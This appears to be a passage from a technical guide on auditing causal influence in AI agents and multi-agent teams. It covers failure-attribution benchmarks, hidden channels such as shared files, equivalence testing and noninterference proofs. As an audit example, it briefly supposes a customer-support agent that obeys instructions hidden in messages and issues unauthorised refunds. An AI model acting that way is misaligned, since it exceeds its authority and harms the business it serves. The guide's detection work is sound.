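Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among them, because the agents' separate effects need not add up to their joint effect. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, the discrepancy between the sum and the joint effect reached 95 per cent. In the example, the AI's later actions account for 26.5 per cent of the total effect, the clinician's for 19.1 per cent and the patient's states for 54.4 per cent. They suggest that if the clinician could not be expected to predict the AI's responses, the clinician should bear only the other 73.5 per cent of the blame. That conclusion depends on a moral judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen, as well as on the calculation.

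The method divides the environment's part among the states according to how much knowing the random events at each step would reduce the variance of the estimated effect. In the example, the patient's state at step 13 gets almost all the credit. Because the method measures uncertainty, a state that is certain to carry the effect may get no share. If the environment and all the agents are deterministic, every state scores zero.

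The agents' scores can contain misleading zeros too. In another experiment, a language model called the Planner instructed two simulated actors that delivered coloured objects. The researchers made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one. In response, the Planner sent that actor to the green delivery point, while the other actor carried on as before. The Planner and the other actor scored zero, and the actor with the green object got all the credit assigned to the agents.

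The other actor scored zero because it didn't respond. The Planner did respond, but it also scored zero because it can affect the world only through the actors, and the calculation sets their moves directly. B in our chain would score zero for the same reason, although all of A's influence passes through it. If we copy B's summary from the alternative run but keep C's recorded decision, the machine's state can't change. To measure the Planner's contribution, we would have to keep its old instruction and let the actor respond to it.

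### Randomising agents' actions

An auditor may want to know which agents matter before tracing any paths. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call an agent important at a given moment if replacing its action with a random one would change the team's reward a lot. Trying every combination would take too many runs, so they train a masking agent for each team member to decide when to randomise that member's action. The masking agents learn to randomise as many actions as they can while keeping the average reward close to the original. The agents whose actions they rarely randomise are the important ones.

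Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including simulated battles and football. At each step they randomised the action of the agent ranked most important, and divided the change in reward by the change from randomising the action of a randomly chosen agent. A score of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance. In a battle with 27 agents, their method scored 1.60, while attribution based on the gradients of the agents' policies scored 1.12. Their method had the highest score in every task, but scored only 1.34 and 1.22 in the two football tasks.

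The method itself learns to randomise actions, so a test that randomises them favours it. In a second test, Chen and colleagues instead added noise to the selected agent's observations, and their method's selections again reduced the reward most in all seven tasks.

The method lets the rest of the run respond, so it can detect delayed effects and effects through other agents. But it treats agents as unimportant if randomising them changes the average reward only slightly, so the opposite effects of two agents could cancel out. If randomising a helpful agent lowers the reward by 5 points and randomising a harmful one raises it by 5, the masking agents can randomise both, and both will look unimportant. An agent whose work a teammate can take over may also look unimportant.

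### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of language-model agents fails, developers often ask another model to read the transcript and name the agent and step responsible. They first need to define "responsible", because the answer can be the first step in a chain or the last, depending on which current definition they use.

Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, identifies the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead identifies the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose a machine is unsafe, but agent A reports "safe", agent B repeats it and agent C starts the machine. Correcting A's message would probably have prevented the failure, so the first definition selects A's message. The second selects C's action, because until then B could still have written "unsafe" and C could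 still have refused. An auditor looking for indirect influence needs the first definition because it can select A's message.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that methods scored poorly in earlier tests largely because the benchmarks accept only one. The first methods tested on Who&When, for example, found the labelled step in 25.5 per cent of cases in one of its two sets of runs and 8.8 per cent in the other. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models generally scored below 10 per cent. Its own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on failures labelled by replaying runs and injecting faults, outperformed much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent.

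High scores can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always choosing the last step as the decisive one was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the data they examined. This rule did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. In their own collection of customer-service runs, replay could confirm such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the label marked the point where it gave up. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position-only rule from a method's accuracy. The methods they tested showed no gain on give-up failures after this subtraction.

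Some benchmarks avoid the problem by creating failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the error turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 labelled failures, from both single agents and teams. Because the selection leaves out errors that a later agent corrected, the benchmark can't show how often teams recover from mistakes.

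*ReplayRCA* scores models without using labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and its score is the gain in success rate over a placebo that repeats the original action. The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, although its lead over the other models was not statistically reliable. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. The score measures a causal effect, but the runs each involved a single agent, and a good place to repair a run may not be where the failure began.

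Auditors who replay team conversations need to be careful about who appears to have sent each message. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* cites an experiment in which a model explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared in messages from a user, a tool or a memory store than when the same claims appeared in its own reasoning. If an auditor pastes B's summary into C's prompt as a user message, C might therefore respond differently even though the words are the same.

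### Channels that nobody declared

An auditor usually draws the causal graph of a team of agents from the messages the agents send each other. Such a graph leaves out any influence that passes through shared files, databases or caches.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one repository. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when the testers reset the repository to a correct version before each bug, but only 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. Inherited files accounted for 48 per cent of the later failures. An early edit could therefore cause a later failure through the files it changed, without any message between agents.

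Holding the known mediators fixed can reveal a hidden channel. In our chain, we fix B's summary at "safe" and change A's message from "safe" to "unsafe". If the summary is the only route, C still starts the machine 95 per cent of the time. If the figure falls to 70 per cent, C must be getting information from A some other way, perhaps from an inspection file that both can open. We can restore the file from the "safe" run and test again. If the figure returns to 95 per cent, the file carried the extra influence; otherwise, at least one more channel is open. The test can miss a channel that C uses only when the summary is unclear, so we should repeat it with other summaries.

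An auditor testing the effect of an early mistake has to decide whether to correct the files as well as the messages. Correcting only the messages measures how they affect later agents when the files are already damaged. It can also create a situation that would never occur, such as an error-free message history alongside a broken repository. Measuring the mistake's total effect requires starting the rerun before the mistake or correcting both the messages and the files.

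Restoring the files may not restore everything that affects a run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a test of 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The snapshots matched the originals byte for byte, but they left out the position in the stream of random numbers. As a result, runs from the snapshots differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The restored copies all matched each other, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the problem.

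## Telling indirect influence from no influence

We can run two tests to find out whether an input that scores zero at the decision step matters indirectly. In the first, we change the input but hold every mediator at its recorded value. In the second, we change the input and rerun everything that follows.

| Effect with the mediators held fixed | Effect when everything is rerun | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
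| Zero | Non-zero | The input acts indirectly, through the mediators. |
| Non-zero | Zero | There is a direct path, but something cancels or compensates for it. |
| Zero | Zero | Neither test has detected any influence yet. |
| Non-zero | Non-zero | There is a direct path, and there may be an indirect one too. |

The light in the original corridor has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of 0.90, so its influence is indirect. The tests don't identify which mediator carries that influence, so we would still have to block each route in turn to find out.

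If a direct effect disappears when we rerun everything, a later step may have compensated for it, as when the robot arm completed its task by a different route. Recording the outcome at several points would show such compensation. If the outcomes never differ, a mediated path is probably cancelling the direct one.

When both effects are non-zero, the difference between them is the total indirect effect. An indirect path can exist even when the difference is zero, as it did for the agent that turned left if it either saw or remembered green. We therefore also need to put the changed memory into a baseline run.

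The wall has two zeros because the agent ignores it. Inputs that matter can produce two zeros as well.

### False zeros and how to expose them

An input's effects through two indirect paths can cancel. For example, a green light might make a left turn more likely through the agent's memory and less likely, by the same amount, through its position. Changing the light then has no effect on the chance of a left turn, whether we let memory and position both change in response or hold both fixed. If we hold only the position fixed, the effect through memory appears.

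A second copy of the information can also hide an input's influence. A résumé might give the applicant's name in the heading and again in an email address. If an auditor changes only the heading, a model could still infer the original name from the address. The auditor should look for copies and change them all at once. Copies inside a network are harder to find, because a backup component can seem to have no effect until the main components are disabled.

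Some outputs change only when a score crosses a threshold. Suppose a lender approves every application that scores at least 60, and a different name lowers an applicant's score from 74 to 66. The lender approves both versions, so an auditor who records only approvals finds no effect. The same drop of 8 points would turn a score of 65 into a rejection. The auditor should compare the scores themselves or, without access to them, test applications near the threshold.

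An influence may appear only in rare conditions. For example, the customer-support agent might obey instructions hidden in a message only when the order is more than a year old, which is true of one request in 200. A random sample of 100 requests would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no such order, and reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 600 requests. Testing unusual conditions deliberately takes fewer requests, but the auditor has to think of those conditions first.

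A test can also miss an influence by ending too early. An agent might save a note that it reads only at the start of its next session, so a test that covers one session would show no change in its behaviour. The auditor can compare everything the system has stored at the end of both runs. If the notes differ, the influence could still appear later. If the system's complete state and its surroundings are identical in both runs, and later steps use the same random numbers, the runs cannot differ later.

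The replacement may not change the property that matters. An auditor testing for racial bias learns little by replacing "Emily" with "Anne", because the model may associate both names with the same race. Using several replacements and checking that each one changes the intended property can reduce this problem.

Finally, an input can have opposite effects in different cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a medical study in which drinking alcohol made a stomach infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. The average effect across all ages could be close to zero.

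*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that similar average accuracy can hide differences in individual answers. Singh compared two methods of compressing the same language model on 1,000 mathematics problems, using five random seeds. Accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1 per cent of answers were right only with one method and 8.5 per cent only with the other. Of 1,707 published comparisons, 145 showed no difference in accuracy, yet in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

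Singh was comparing models, but the same check works for inputs. An auditor can pair each run on the original input with a run on the changed input, then count the changes in each direction. As with the résumé summaries, the auditor should compare these counts with those from rerunning the unchanged input.

### How much a small test can rule out

Suppose we run the corridor 100 times with a brown wall and 100 times with a white one, and the agent turns left 50 times with each. The observed difference is zero, but the true difference could be larger. If *p* is the chance of a left turn and *n* is the number of runs with each colour, the 95 per cent interval extends this far on either side of the observed difference:

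1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.5, this gives:

| Runs with each colour | 95% interval around the observed difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 percentage points |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 percentage points |

Even if 100 runs per colour show no difference, there may still be an effect of 10 points, which could matter a great deal in hiring.

We can also calculate the smallest effect the test would reliably detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this size for each of its null results, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error. An effect that large has an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. For the corridor, it is about 20 points with 100 runs per colour and 6.3 points with 1,000.

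A different rule applies when an event never happens in testing. If its probability is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided *n* is above 30. If the customer-support agent ignores a hidden instruction in all 300 test runs, it could still obey about 1 per cent of the time. At 10,000 such messages a day, that would be about 100 unauthorised refunds daily.

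We can apply the same rule to paired runs that share random numbers. If repainting the wall doesn't change the turn in any of 1,000 pairs, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it changes the turn in fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs. This bound is much more precise than ±4.4 points, but it applies only to the conditions we drew the pairs from.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data provide strong evidence of a difference. A non-significant result can mean that the difference is tiny or that the test was too small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend *equivalence testing* to distinguish these cases. The usual procedure has four steps:

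1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out an effect above the margin.
3. Test whether they rule out an effect below minus the margin.
4. Conclude that the effect is negligible only if both tests succeed.

At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent interval lies inside the margin. A statistically significant effect can still pass if the data show that it is very small.

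The margin depends on what the result is for. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. Earlier work suggests that the muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3 to do this, so researchers could set a margin of 0.1. If the change in pH were within that margin, acidity alone would not explain the drug's effect. An auditor could do the same with a 10-point gap in interview rates. If the auditor showed that names change the rate by less than 2 points, names alone would not explain the gap.

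To rule out an effect of 2 points in the corridor, we need a 90 per cent interval narrower than ±2 points. With a base rate of one half, this is impossible with fewer than about 3,400 runs per colour, even if the observed difference is exactly zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true effect is zero, we need:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin² = 0.5 × 8.56 / 0.02² ≈ 10,700 runs per colour

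The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level of each test, and the 1.282 from requiring both tests to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of runs needed. If the true effect were 1 point and the margin stayed at 2, we would need about 31,000 runs per colour, because the true effect would be closer to the margin.

Pairing reduces these numbers. When the true average effect is zero, we can replace 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula with the share of pairs whose outcomes differ. If 5 per cent differ, about 1,070 pairs are enough.

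Singh's comparison had a much higher share, 17.7 per cent. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points would require 2,730 problems, but that number gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80 per cent chance of success. When there is no true difference, both tests have only about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding together. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 3,780 problems.

More runs don't always help if they repeat the wrong thing. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, study comparisons between training methods, where results vary for two reasons:

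variance of one trained model's score = variance between training runs + variance from the choice of test items

Adding test items reduces only the second term. In one earlier study, two methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers trained only two models with each method. With an equivalence margin of 0.01, such a study had about a 3 per cent chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. An 80 per cent chance would have required 12 models per method, even if the methods were identical.

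An auditor who reruns one résumé 10,000 times gets a precise answer for that résumé but learns little about other applicants. It would be better to use many résumés with fewer runs of each.

If nobody chose a margin in advance, the auditor can still report which effects the data exclude. One comparison in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had an estimated effect of −0.088 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. The data excluded effects of 0.174 standard deviations or more in either direction. The paper calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence, because they came from the data. When a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper recommends calling the result inconclusive.

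### Positive controls and many inputs

A large test can still miss an influence if it blocks the wrong path or uses an unsuitable replacement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For AI systems, an auditor can help answer this question by running the same test on a *positive control*, an input known to have an indirect influence.

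In the corridor, we can use the light as a control for the wall. If changing the light has no effect in our test, we have probably replayed a recorded memory or stopped the test too soon, so we can't use the zero for the wall to judge whether the wall has any influence.

The light's effect of 0.90 is so large that even a poor test would detect it. To make a weaker control, we can compare runs that all have a red light with runs in which one light in 45 is green. The average effect is then 0.90/45, or 0.02. This control checks whether we have enough runs to detect a small effect. To check for influence through the agent's position, we also need a control that acts through position.

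An auditor may have to create a control. In the hiring pipeline, the auditor could instruct a test copy of the summarising model to write a warmer final sentence whenever a résumé mentions chess, but to leave chess out of the summary. If the audit doesn't find that chess affects the scores, it could also miss a name that affects them in the same way.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) includes a similar check for an equivalence test of language models with different *routers*, the components that choose which parts of a network process each token. All ten pairs in the main comparison were equivalent within a margin of 0.03 on the models' prediction error, but only five were within 0.02. A control with another type of router had an error 0.033 lower, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so the measurement was sensitive enough to detect a difference. But the paper also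 used a margin of 0.05, under which even the control would count as equivalent.

Testing many inputs also raises the chance of a false alarm. If we test 20 inputs that have no influence, each at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and 1,000 runs per version, this widens each interval from ±4.4 to ±6.8 points, which makes it easier to miss a real influence.

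An auditor who claims that all 20 inputs have negligible effects doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because every equivalence test has to pass. But this is unlikely to happen even when no input has any effect. If the tests are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass is only about 1 per cent. If the auditor instead selects the inputs that passed and claims that each has a negligible effect, the correction is necessary.

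### When absence can be proved

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero unless it covers the entire population. For a small program, we can test every case. If a deterministic agent has three inputs with ten possible values each, we can run all 1,000 combinations. For larger systems, we need a proof based on the system's structure.

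The simplest proof that an input has no influence uses a causal graph. If the graph is correct and complete, and has no directed path from the input to the outcome, changing the input can't change the outcome. The graph should come from the system's code and connections. A graph inferred from logs isn't enough, because causal discovery can remove real links. The graph must also include shared files, caches and any other channel between components.

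In a transformer, an *attention mask* determines which positions each position may take information from. Most language models use a mask that blocks all later positions, so a later word in a prompt can't affect how the model processes an earlier one.

Masks that block other connections need more care. Suppose a prompt contains a private note, a public document and a question, in that order. An engineer blocks attention from the question to the note, but the document can still attend to the note. We can write this as a matrix *M*, with a 1 wherever the row may use information from the column:

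| | Note | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With one attention layer, the note can't affect the model's answer at the question's position. With two layers, the document's position can take in information from the note and pass it to the question's position. This indirect path appears in *M*² as a 1 in the entry for the question and the note. To close this path, the engineer also has to block attention from the document to the note.

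Even then, the proof covers only influence through attention. In models that number positions from the start of the prompt, a longer note would change the position numbers of everything after it. The note could also affect the answer if the model writes text that depends on the note and then reads that text.

Computer security has a stricter standard. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*, which means that nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with group G's commands deleted. Group G does not interfere with user *u* if, for every possible *w*:

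what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *P*(*w*)

This is like deleting an input and rerunning the system, except that the result must hold for every possible sequence, so it covers influence through any number of intermediate steps inside the system. For example, if a group's commands for creating, changing and deleting a file don't interfere with *u*, then *u* can't find out from the system whether the group has created the file.

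Nobody can test every sequence, so proofs usually work one step at a time. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, describe several versions of this method. To prove that the wall doesn't affect the corridor agent, we could call two states equivalent if they differ only in the wall's colour, then prove two things:

- The agent takes the same action in equivalent states.
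- Equivalent states are still equivalent after each step.

If both conditions hold, the agent will take the same actions throughout two runs that start with different wall colours and use the same random numbers. The second condition rules out indirect influence, because if the agent stored the wall's colour in memory, the states would no longer be equivalent after the first step.

Nelson and colleagues surveyed verified systems with computer-checked proofs, including operating-system kernels, and found four kinds of specification with different guarantees. Some rule out leaks of one process's memory contents to another but allow leaks of how much memory it uses. An auditor therefore needs to check exactly what the proof covers. Goguen and Meseguer's model also leaves out information that users get from outside the system.

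It is difficult to prove that no path connects an input to a trained network's action, because few of the network's weights are exactly zero. If a wall is in the image the network receives, a path almost certainly connects the wall to the action. It is easier to crop the wall out of the image first, then prove that no other path remains.

### When an optimal agent has no reason to respond

Sometimes a path exists but an agent would gain nothing by using it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this with *causal influence diagrams*, causal graphs that also mark an agent's decision and its *utility*, the quantity it is meant to maximise. A policy *responds* to a variable if setting the variable to another value would change the decision in at least one possible case. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

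Everitt and colleagues prove that we can check for this on the graph, for agents that make a single decision:

1. Remove the arrow into the decision from any observation that, according to the graph, provides no information about the utility once we know the decision and the agent's other observations.
2. See whether a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision.

If no path remains, the variable has no response incentive. If a path remains, the variable may have a response incentive, depending on the actual probabilities and utilities.

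Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. In the graph, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so we remove its arrow into the prediction. The path from race through school to the prediction remains. The model can therefore have an incentive to respond to race, but not to gender. Removing the school from the model's inputs would eliminate this incentive.

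An input can influence an agent's decision only if the agent has both a way to respond to it and a reason to. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who has to decide whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The number of graduate students in the class can affect the decision, because the lecturer knows it and it is relevant. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are known but irrelevant, so they don't affect the decision. Student illness is relevant, but it doesn't affect the decision either, because the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

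A trained agent may respond to a variable even without a response incentive. The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, and other optimal policies may not. Suppose students from one school are equally likely to get an A or a B, whatever their gender. A model that predicts A for men and B for women is right half the time, and so is a model that predicts A for everyone. Both are optimal, but the first responds to gender.

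Trained agents are also rarely optimal. If men happened to get higher grades in a small training set, the model could learn to use gender even though gender has no value for new applicants. Agents can also form habits, like the T-maze agents that learned to rely on their location. The graph could be wrong, or training could reward something other than the utility it shows.

Everitt and colleagues note that their criteria require known causal relationships and can't compare the strength of different incentives. Auditors will find the criteria most useful for choosing what to test. In the university's model, race is worth testing early because optimal predictions may depend on it. Gender is also worth testing because it is an input to the model. An auditor can leave out a variable only if the graph is complete and shows no directed path from that variable to the decision.

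### What an audit report can say

Published claims of equivalence often lack the evidence to support them. Singh examined 16 claims that compressed language models performed as well as the originals. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none included individual results for the tasks in question. Singh recommends that such reports state the margin, use a paired test, show changes in each direction, compare the sample size with the size required, and publish the individual results.

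Auditors should also say how they scored the outcome. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting answers from the same text raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

These are the strongest conclusions that each kind of evidence supports:

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Zero at the decision step only | "The final step did not respond to this input when we held everything else fixed. We did not test for indirect influence." |
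| Zero with the mediators fixed, non-zero when rerun | "The input affects the outcome indirectly, through at least one of the mediators we held fixed." |
| No significant effect in a rerun, with no margin set in advance | "We did not detect an effect. The data exclude effects of X points or more." |
| The same result, but X is too large to be useful | "The result is inconclusive." |
| A 90% interval inside a margin set in advance, and a successful positive control | "Under the conditions we tested, this change had an average effect smaller than the margin." |
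| No events in *n* runs | "We saw no events. Under these conditions, the rate could be as high as 3/*n*." |
| No response incentive | "An optimal system would not need to respond to this input. We have not shown that this system ignores it." |
| A proof that no path exists | "The input cannot affect the outcome through any channel covered by the proof." |

For the wall, an auditor might write: "Repainting the wall from brown to white changed the share of left turns by 0.3 percentage points (90 per cent interval −0.8 to 1.4), based on 10,700 runs with each colour. The whole interval is within the 2-point margin we set in advance. The same test detected a 2-point effect that the light had through the agent's memory. We did not test other wall colours or longer corridors."
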